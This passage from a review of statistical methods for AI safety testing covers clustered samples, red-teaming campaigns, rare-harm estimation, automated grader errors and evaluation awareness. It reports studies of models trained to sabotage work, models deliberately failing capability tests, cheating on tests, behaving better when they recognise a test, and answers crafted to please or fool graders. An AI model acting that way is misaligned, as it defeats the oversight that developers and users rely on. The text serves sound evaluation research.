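Correlation between related answers can greatly reduce the effective sample size, although most measurements of this come from outside safety research. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied which people and firms language models mention, had models answer 120 prompts 20 times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation near 0.9 among them.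 Its effective sample size was therefore only about 130, too small to separate the three leading models. In safety research, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that treating every output in one of its measurements as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that correcting for clusters of related questions made standard errors up to three times as large. Testers would need nine times as many clusters to offset a threefold increase.

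For a clean result, the design effect is only a rough guide. Suppose testers send 300 prompts, ten variants of each of 30 templates, and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, which suggests an effective sample of 158 and a 20% chance that a model with a 1% harm rate passes. The beta-binomial model, which Kaur prefers and which represents the variation between templates, gives about 12%. Either way, the chance is well above the intended 5%. Under the beta-binomial model, testers would need 43 templates, or 430 prompts, to reduce it to 5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) similarly found that standard intervals can fail on small, clustered tests. Of the methods it compared, only a Bayesian one that modelled the clusters was accurate at every sample size.

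Correlation can also affect the whole test at once. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a safety system for a nuclear power plant and finds that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic". Software with an unacceptably high failure rate can still be very likely to get through extensive testing without a failure. The same could happen with a language model that refuses every request written in one familiar style. If every test template used that style, no correction based on templates would reveal the problem.

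### A red-teaming campaign counts as one trial

An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the previous answers, has run one trial. The messages are not independent, so counting them as a hundred trials in the rule of three would greatly overstate the evidence. A second trial requires a different person, or a fresh run of an automated attacker, with nothing carried over from the first.

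One campaign can still be worth thousands of prompts if it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is then:

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to cut the odds as much, if the unacceptable harm rate were 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together would cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6. If it succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence about which kind was being tested. A high attack success rate against unacceptable models is therefore not enough to make a good test.

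To estimate the 90% figure, testers need a positive control, a model already known to be dangerous. They run the same campaign against it and count how often the campaign succeeds. They also need acceptable models for comparison, which are harder to find because someone has to establish that they are acceptable.

Testers need more than a handful of runs on a positive control. If five campaigns out of five succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 55%. At that rate, if campaigns on acceptable models succeed 10% of the time, a failed campaign only halves the odds that a model is dangerous, instead of cutting them ninefold as it would at a 90% rate. Testers would need 29 successes out of 29 to show that the rate is at least 90%.

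#### Planted saboteurs

Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, but didn't train them to hide it. They then ran a light version of the audit on these three models and two benign ones. A human auditor, working with an automated one, had two hours to tell which models were saboteurs and identified all five correctly.

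On its own, the automated auditor found only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them. A developer that relied on the summary would have missed two models that sometimes explicitly stated their intention to sabotage.

Five models are enough to show that the audit can work, but not to measure its error rates. Catching three out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarm on two benign models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The experiment also didn't measure the detection rate for a model that hides its sabotage or recognises the audit. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with the company mainly about sensitivity, partly because the alignment assessment had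 missed some minor misbehaviour.

Subtler sabotage is much harder to catch. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors read records of research projects, some with planted sabotage. They flagged sabotage in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged records and 17 of 49 audits of benign ones. The likelihood ratio of a clean verdict is (25/55) / (32/49), or about 0.70, which lowers a 50% chance of sabotage only to 41%. This ratio is uncertain because the 104 audits covered only 22 different records.

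Planted effects are just as useful for checking other kinds of test. *CleanScore* (2026) planted advantages of known size to check an audit of whether models do better on the published form of benchmark questions than on other versions. With 100 source questions, the audit never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less, and it detected a twenty-point advantage only 4% of the time. Finding no advantage in an audit that small is almost no evidence that none exists, so the researchers registered a larger one.

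### Clean results on tasks with several steps

When a dangerous task is so long that models almost never complete it, testers can divide it into steps and test the model on each one separately. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with a four-step task, and two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at every step.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that how much those 40 failures prove depends on what happens after the model makes a mistake. The goal was to claim with 97.5% confidence that the model had at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the model back to the start, it has to pass all four steps in a row, and the 40 failures support the claim for up to 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, it only has to pass each step once, and the same failures support the claim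 for only 10 attempts.

Whether failures erase progress matters more as the number of attempts grows. For a four-step task on which success is rare, allowing the model ten times as many attempts requires about 1.8 times as much testing if failures erase progress, but ten times as much if they don't. Newer models recover from errors better, so they are closer to the second case. The same number of clean test results may therefore support a much weaker claim about a newer model, even if the harm and the number of users haven't changed.

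Testing by steps takes far less effort than testing whole tasks, but it relies on a strong assumption that the tests don't check. The model's chance of passing a step in real use must never be higher than its chance from the testers' prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. This assumption fails if the model learns something useful in an earlier step or has a route to the goal that skips a step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite an earlier finding that step-by-step estimates can understate how often models complete a whole task.

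### Estimating harms too rare to see

A model that does harm once in a million queries would do so about once a day at a million queries a day, and about a thousand times a day at a billion. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about three million trials without harm to rule out a rate that high. Several research groups have looked for methods that need fewer trials.

#### Sampling from an unsafe version

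Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. To estimate the original model's harm rate, they average the weights over all the samples, counting harmless answers as zero.

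The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a harm rate of around one in 10,000, whereas the same number of ordinary samples would most likely have included no harmful cases.

As with repeated red-teaming attempts, sampling more answers revealed more harmful ones. Angell and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the 313 requests. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when they took only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

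Small changes in wording mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of harm rose from 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. Sampling can easily check the second figure but could never verify the first. To estimate the risk in real use, testers therefore gain more from varying the requests than from repeating each one.

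So far the evidence covers only small open models giving single answers without long reasoning. The method as tested requires a grader that recognises the harm and access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have.

#### Extending the trend

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst cases in a large deployment from a much smaller test. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no harm at all and still show that a few queries came closer than the rest. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

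score = −log(−log *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that one query in 90,000 would exceed. That score is their forecast for the worst query in a deployment of 90,000.

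Tests of the method used Claude models from 2024 and queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, it did so 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

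This accuracy is enough to warn a developer that a harm will probably appear after release, but not to show that a model is below a limit of one in 3,000, because the forecast may be wrong by a factor of ten or much more. The study's largest deployments were also at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion would extend the line a thousand times further, and no one has checked whether it stays straight over that range.

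*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tries to estimate the probabilities of much rarer events, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The experiments used tiny models of one to four layers, and the event was the model choosing a particular next word, not a harmful act. At these probabilities, some estimators often returned exactly zero because they never found an input that triggered the event, while another tended to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone auditing for catastrophes may prefer the one that errs high. That seems sensible, as long as anyone who later uses the estimate knows about the bias.

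### Test prompts and real use

Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Anyone who uses the rule of three to make a claim about deployment assumes this too. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Kaur points out that the real queries came from ordinary users, so the test prompts may be much closer to what attackers send. Checking that would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

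More testing does not solve this problem. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the test, and the model responds harmfully to half of these. The harm rate in use is then at least one in 2,000, above the limit of one in 3,000 in the rising-stakes example. Testers could run 8,986 trials, or a million, without seeing a harmful response.

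## How do graders' errors change the reported result?

A test that finds no harmful answers is evidence of safety only if it would have detected one. People can't read millions of answers, so testers usually use an automated grader, a language model that marks each answer as harmful or harmless. Graders miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones. A grader's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful answers it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly harmless answers it flags.

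### From the true rate to the reported rate

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 500 of them are harmful. A grader with a TPR of 0.76 flags 380 of the harmful answers. If its FPR is 0.16, it also flags 80 of the harmless ones. The tester then reports 460 harmful answers out of 1,000, or 46%, although the true rate is 50%. The same reasoning gives the expected result for any grader:

expected reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

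Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a grader can make two equally safe models look different. Suppose a second model also has a true rate of 50%, but the grader flags 90% of its harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones. The tester would then report 60%. The grader is right about 80% of the answers from each model, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. More test questions would not shrink the 14-point gap either, because it comes from bias, not random error.

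Graders can make more errors on some models than on others. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, had a distinctive safe way of responding that two graders often marked as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Errors can also depend on the method of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks which confuse a model may produce more muddled answers, and that common graders tend to count some of these as successful attacks.

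### False alarms when harm is rare

At low harm rates, false alarms can make up most of the reported figure. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, a model with a true rate of 1% gets a reported rate of:

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0585, or 5.85%

If the developer halves the true rate, the reported rate falls only to about 5.4%. Even a perfectly safe model would have a reported rate of 5%, or about 15 false alarms in 299 trials, so the clean result the developer hoped for is practically impossible with this grader.

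People can remove the false alarms by reviewing every flagged answer. In 10,000 answers from the model with a 1% harm rate, the grader flags 585, of which 90 are harmful. Reviewing those 585 is far less work than reading all 10,000, but it misses the 10 harmful answers that the grader didn't flag.

When a grader misses harmful answers, a test that finds no harm is weaker evidence that the model is safe. To keep the chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, testers need 299 trials with no harm flagged if the grader catches every harmful answer, 332 if it catches 90% of them (a TPR of 0.90) and 598 if it catches half. If the grader misses every example of some kind of harm, no number of trials can rule that harm out.

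False alarms also add up over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, a model that never complies will appear to comply at least once on about 63% of goals after 100 attempts at each.

### An audit of safety graders

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety graders against human labels. The study used five attack methods on four open models, with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. One grader screened the models' answers. People then labelled 6,642 answers it had flagged on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves, and hired labellers did the rest.

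People judged 1,437 of these flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% were actually harmful. The paper prints 78% beside the harmful count and 22% beside the harmless one, but these percentages appear to be swapped.

The researchers then tried four other graders on 2,746 of the labelled answers. Half of these answers were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to plain requests, without any special attack, one grader was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

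A grader that is too strict or too lenient can still rank answers well, and a different cut-off would then correct its errors. The researchers checked how well graders ranked answers using AUROC, the chance that a grader scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.50. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one grader's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so changing the cut-off would not have helped much. The lowest figure came from an attack that uses a grader's feedback to improve, and the highest from a version of the same attack without feedback. This would be expected if searching for answers that one grader flags also finds answers that mislead other graders.

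The researchers corrected each reported success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful. For Gemma 3 1B, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. That attack makes up to 10,000 tries at each request, so the grader had many chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

This correction is incomplete because multiplying by the confirmed share gives TPR × true rate, which equals the true rate only if the first grader misses no harmful answers. People labelled only the answers that grader had flagged, so we can't tell from the audit how many harmful answers the grader missed, and the corrected rates may be too low.

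The audit covered only answers that one grader had already judged harmful, so "coin flip" is too harsh a description of automated grading in general. Most answers in a red-teaming test are refusals or irrelevant text, which graders probably recognise fairly well. The four graders were also fairly old, and one was built on Llama 2. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that larger open models agreed well with people on basic quality and security judgements. The best model had an F1 score of about 96%, which is high only if a grader catches most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. The two results are compatible if graders do well on clear cases and badly on answers that sound harmful but aren't.

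Those ambiguous answers matter a great deal for risk. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* record whether the model tried to comply, not whether the instructions would work, so a confident but useless recipe counts as harmful. The paper cites earlier findings that many apparent jailbreaks produce invented or useless instructions, and that some models deliberately give false answers that sound harmful enough to fool graders. To measure how much a model would help an attacker, a developer needs a grader that can tell working instructions from fake ones.

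The researchers suggest testing on the 41 requests that graders handle most accurately, which raises average accuracy from under 60% to 70%. This makes the scores more reliable, but they then measure the success rate only on requests that are easy to grade. The test might omit a subtle harm simply because graders struggle with it.

Some graders don't return a verdict. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* warns that models trained to be harmless, or available only through a content filter, are unsuitable for grading harmful material because the model refuses or the filter blocks the request. If testers count these missing verdicts as "harmless", they lower the grader's true positive rate on the worst answers.

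### What agreement figures leave out

Developers often justify a grader by its agreement with people, meaning the share of answers on which both give the same verdict. This figure is nearly useless for rare harms. If 1% of answers are harmful, a grader that marks everything as harmless agrees with a perfect human labeller 99% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

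A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader that marks everything as harmless has a kappa of 0. When 1% of answers are harmful, the earlier grader with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 labels 95% of all answers correctly, but its kappa is only about 0.25.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders with about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where the grader picks the better of two chatbot answers, every grader's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Agreement of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because with two equally common verdicts 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.

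Graders did better on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, and models released in 2026 had the four highest scores. But a good result on one benchmark was a poor predictor of the result on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer who has checked a grader only on general chat therefore knows little about how well it grades answers about virology.

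A grader can also be consistent without being right. Norman and colleagues found two graders that almost always repeated their verdicts but clearly favoured an answer because of its position, first or second. Other graders are less stable, and one in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even with the randomness setting at zero.

Neither agreement nor kappa gives the TPR and FPR that the formula needs. Testers can estimate both by giving the grader records whose correct labels they already know. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND did this in *Judge Reliability Harness*. They edited records of AI agents at work so that the agent broke the rules in 16 and followed them in another 16. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged one of the 16 acceptable records. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 but wrongly flagged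 four. If an agent actually broke the rules in 10% of its runs, a tester using Opus 4.5 would report a violation rate of about 12.5%, and one using Gemini would report about 31%.

With 16 records, the detection rate for Opus 4.5 could be anywhere from about 41% to 89%, so these results are too imprecise to rank the graders. Dev and colleagues also made small changes to the text on three of the four benchmarks. On two of those three, the graders did worst after changes to the layout alone, such as extra spaces or blank lines, a sensitivity that wouldn't show up in agreement figures. Newer models may format their answers differently from older ones, and that alone could shift their scores.

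### Changing the grader

Developers also replace their graders, usually with newer models. Suppose a new grader has the same TPR of 0.90 but an FPR of 0.02 instead of 0.05. The reported rate for a model with a 1% harm rate falls from 5.85% to 2.9%, so the model appears about twice as safe even though it has not changed.

The clearest measurements of this effect come from education. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models correlated about equally well with human scores, yet the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on average. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because a grader that takes 200 points off every essay still ranks them in the same order. All five model version changes in the study also shifted the scores, one by 133 points.

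Safety tests that rate harm have the same weakness as essay scoring when a developer compares the score with a fixed threshold. The same model could land above the threshold with a harsh grader and below it with a lenient one.

A newer grader is not always better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the grader. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or versions of two model families, only two showed a statistically significant gain after allowing for the number of comparisons. Both came from replacing a very small model with a slightly larger one. Stronger graders were less biased, but the newest still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

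Testers can link an old grader to a new one by having both score the same saved set of human-labelled answers. In Sunkavalli's study, 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error this method can correct, and the correction reduced an apparent fall of 133 points to 0.1. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes. The method corrects a grader's general harshness or leniency but not its disagreements with people about particular essays.

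### Why panels help less than expected

If five graders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. But real graders tend to make the same mistakes. When Yang and colleagues had one grader vote several times on each item, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for one model family and 0.66 to 0.71 for the other. Under the design-effect formula used for clustered trials, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and about as much as 1.3 at 0.68. The weakest grader was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

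Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent errors would predict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that this is a danger in safety tests, where graders agreed almost unanimously on several of the harmful requests but contradicted the human labels. When three of the four graders were wrong about an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too, and in one case its accuracy was only 17%.

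Panels of graders still have some value. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small graders from different families matched human ratings better than one large grader did. Looking for disagreement within a panel is also a quick way to find answers that people should read. But agreement can't replace human labels, because the graders may all make the same mistakes.

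Letting graders debate does not clearly fix graders' errors. Yang and colleagues paired a small grader with a much stronger one and had them argue over each verdict, which raised accuracy to 89.7%, slightly below the 90.0% that the stronger grader scored alone.

### Correcting the reported rate

If testers know a grader's TPR and FPR, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

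For the reported rate of 5.85%, the correction gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. Epidemiologists have used it since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction works badly for rare harms because it depends heavily on the FPR. Suppose the true FPR is 5% but the testers estimate it at 4%. The corrected rate is then 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. If they estimate it at 6%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. To know the FPR to within half a percentage point, they would need human labels for about 7,300 harmless answers, and the corrected rate would still be uncertain by about 0.6 points either way. If people instead labelled 7,300 random answers from the model, they could estimate a 1% harm rate to within about 0.2 points without a grader.

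The correction is much more useful for common behaviours, provided the grader can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The correction's denominator, TPR − FPR, measures this ability and is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. Because the correction divides by J, a J of 0.1 multiplies any error in the numerator by ten.

#### Sharing a calibration between models

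Human labels are expensive, so testers may measure a grader's TPR and FPR on one model and use the same figures for others. In the earlier example of two models with true rates of 50%, the grader had a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model. Using these figures for both models corrects the first model's rate from 46% to 50% but changes the second's from 60% to 73%, which widens the false gap between them from 14 percentage points to 23.

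*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which shared calibration made a wrong comparison worse. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and two larger models graded them. Measured against the known answers, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the graders' raw scores put it about 12 points behind. After correction with shared calibration, Gemma was 33 points behind with one grader and 22 with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

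The confident wrong answer arose because both graders were much better at marking Qwen's answers (J = 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma's (J = 0.09 and 0.18). Calibrating separately for each model and using the same formula removed that error, but left one grader with an interval from about −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

Another method, PPI++, did better. It put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points, roughly three times the true difference. PPI++ starts from a model's accuracy on the human-labelled answers and adjusts it by how much the grader's scores differ between the labelled and unlabelled answers. When the grader is poor, the method gives this adjustment little weight and relies mostly on the human labels.

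A shared correction can mislead even when a grader's J is similar for both models. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and neither grader's J differed significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. A developer comparing a new model with its predecessor will often face a near-tie like this.

### The cost of recalibrating for each new model

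The safest practice is to collect fresh human labels whenever a new model arrives. Better statistical methods can somewhat reduce the number of labels needed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate, TPR and FPR together, from a small set of answers with human labels and a much larger set with only a grader's verdicts. The method restricts the TPR and FPR to values that the human labels make plausible, which stops the estimate from drifting when there are few labels. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when it grouped the answers by the grader's confidence. It still requires human labels for answers from the model under test.

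Safer models make the TPR harder to measure. About 100 truly harmful answers are enough to measure a TPR of 0.90 to within roughly six points. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, people have to label about 10,000 random answers to find that many, and if 0.01% are harmful, they have to label about a million. Labelling only the answers that the grader flags doesn't solve this, because those answers include none of the harmful ones it missed.

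Testers can estimate the grader's true positive rate (TPR) with less work by using a positive control. They take harmful answers from a version of the model without its safeguards, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many the grader catches. This measures the TPR on the unsafe version's answers, so testers still have to argue that the rare harmful answers from the model being tested would look similar. If that model complies only partly or indirectly, its harmful answers may be much harder to recognise.

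### Do graders keep up with stronger models?

A grader may make more errors when it has less expertise than the model it grades. It could accept a mistake that only an expert would notice, or reject a correct method that is unfamiliar to it. The JudgeBench results show that graders are improving too, so the extent of this problem depends on whether they improve as quickly as the models they grade.

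There is little direct evidence on whether graders make more errors as models grow more capable, and it is mixed. In Fiedler's biology comparison, both graders were much worse at marking the more accurate model, mainly because they accepted too many of its wrong answers. This may be because a better model makes more convincing mistakes, but the comparison covers only two small models, which also differ in style. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by contrast, graders found answers from the smaller models slightly harder to judge. A proper test would have the same graders score increasingly capable models and would compare their verdicts with expert labels for each model.

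Self-preference is the tendency of a model to rate its own output too highly. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Self-preference concerns the quality of an answer, and a model may not be equally lenient about harm in its own answers. Still, a developer that grades a new model with the same model or a close relative risks a TPR that is too low for that model in particular. *Beyond Leaderboards* recommends a grader from a different family when comparing companies' models, though one of its own tests doesn't follow this advice. Using a different family may not remove the bias entirely. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work linking self-preference to how familiar a text is to the grader, and similar text may be familiar to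 models from different companies.

Stronger models may also be better at pleasing graders. After trying GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but it describes how the same grader could become less accurate as models improve.

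### How well do human graders agree?

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people make mistakes too. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful. Human labellers catch all 100 but also mark 2% of the harmless answers, or 198, as harmful. A perfect automated grader would flag only the 100, so compared with the human labels it would appear to miss two thirds of the harmful answers. When harm is rare, testers therefore need human labels that are more accurate than the grader they are checking.

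Agreement between people varies greatly with the task. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an answer was harmful. Yang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 between people for a broad set of comparisons between two answers, but only 0.56 for rating answers to technical questions on a three-level scale. On the technical questions, the best automated grader reached a kappa of 0.62 with people, slightly higher than people reached with one another. At that point, human labels can no longer show whether a new grader is an improvement.

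None of these figures covers experts grading biology or hacking answers. In hacking, testers can often avoid grader error by having a program check whether an attack worked. In biology, they usually can't carry out a dangerous protocol to see if it succeeds, so they rely on experts to judge whether it would. The feasibility scores in Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5.2, none of which exceeded 3 out of 10, are such judgments. A highest score of 3 is reassuring if two experts typically differ by one point on that scale, but much less so if they typically differ by four. Testers can measure the typical difference by having two experts score the same reports without conferring.

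## What is a result worth if the model recognises or cheats the test?

Even a perfect grader can only score what the model did during the test. If the model acted differently because it was in a test, the score may not reflect how it behaves in real use. This can happen in three ways, which bias results in different directions.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which makes the measured rate of harm too low. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

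A model may score low on purpose in a capability test, which makes it look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. Suppose a developer treats a score below 50% on a hacking test as evidence of safety. A model that can solve 70% of the tasks but deliberately fails in four runs out of ten scores 42%. The result looks like ordinary under-elicitation, but a larger token budget won't fix it. The incidents of 2026 described below include no clear case of deliberate failure. This is weak evidence that such failure is rare, because a model that fails convincingly looks like one that can't do the task. Testers can at least check their methods on a positive control, a model they have trained to fail on purpose.

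A model may also cheat to score high, for instance by finding the answers instead of working them out. This inflates its capability score and makes it look more dangerous than its skills justify. But cheating is also evidence of what the model is willing to do, and testers lose that evidence if they delete the runs where it cheated.

### The same model with a lower harm rate

The effect of recognition on a measured harm rate is a weighted average:

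measured rate = share recognised × rate when recognised + share unrecognised × rate when unrecognised

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs it does not recognise as tests and never misbehaves in those it does recognise. If it recognises 30% of test runs, the measured rate is 0.7 × 2%, or 1.4%. If recognition rises to 80%, the measured rate falls to 0.2 × 2%, or 0.4%. The model appears 3.5 times as safe, but it still misbehaves 2% of the time in real use, provided it doesn't mistake real use for a test.

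Clean results also become weaker evidence. If this model recognised no tests, it would have only a 0.2% chance of getting through 299 trials without misbehaving. If it recognised 80% of them, the chance would be 30%, because only the roughly 60 trials it didn't recognise could reveal misbehaviour. Testers would then need about 1,500 trials to get 299 that the model didn't recognise. If it recognised every test, no number of trials would be enough.

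If testers knew every run in which the model had recognised the test, they could exclude those runs and recover the true 2%. If they can identify only some of them, the corrected rate is still too low. For example, if the model recognises the test in 80% of runs and testers detect this in 40% of all runs, the corrected rate is 0.4% / 0.6, or about 0.7%. The remaining runs may also be unusual, for example because they offered less temptation to misbehave.

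### How often do models recognise tests?

Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

Anthropic's latest figures come from automated audits, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examines the model's internal activity. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test is connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

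Those figures don't show whether awareness made the model's choices better or worse. cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. If the audit catches every case, the formula above sets a rough limit on the size. If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly in the 43% of runs where awareness shaped a choice, its harm rate in the other runs would be 1.75 times the measured rate. Under the same assumption, the increase from 32% to 43% would by itself lower a measured rate by only about a sixth.

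Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, as Mowshowitz noted in November. These results aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the tests and definitions differ.

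The clearest comparison between models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, gave eight models the same 100 simulated hacking scenarios. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and every other model did so in less than 10%.

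Greater capability probably makes it easier for a model to recognise a test, but other factors matter too. Claude Mythos 5, a very capable model, raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of its runs. Newer Claude models raised this possibility much more often.

Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse, so Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recognition. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make its measured harm rate too low. The measured rate would be too high if the model thinks its surroundings are simulated and does harmful things it wouldn't do to real people.

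### Recognition that a model doesn't write down

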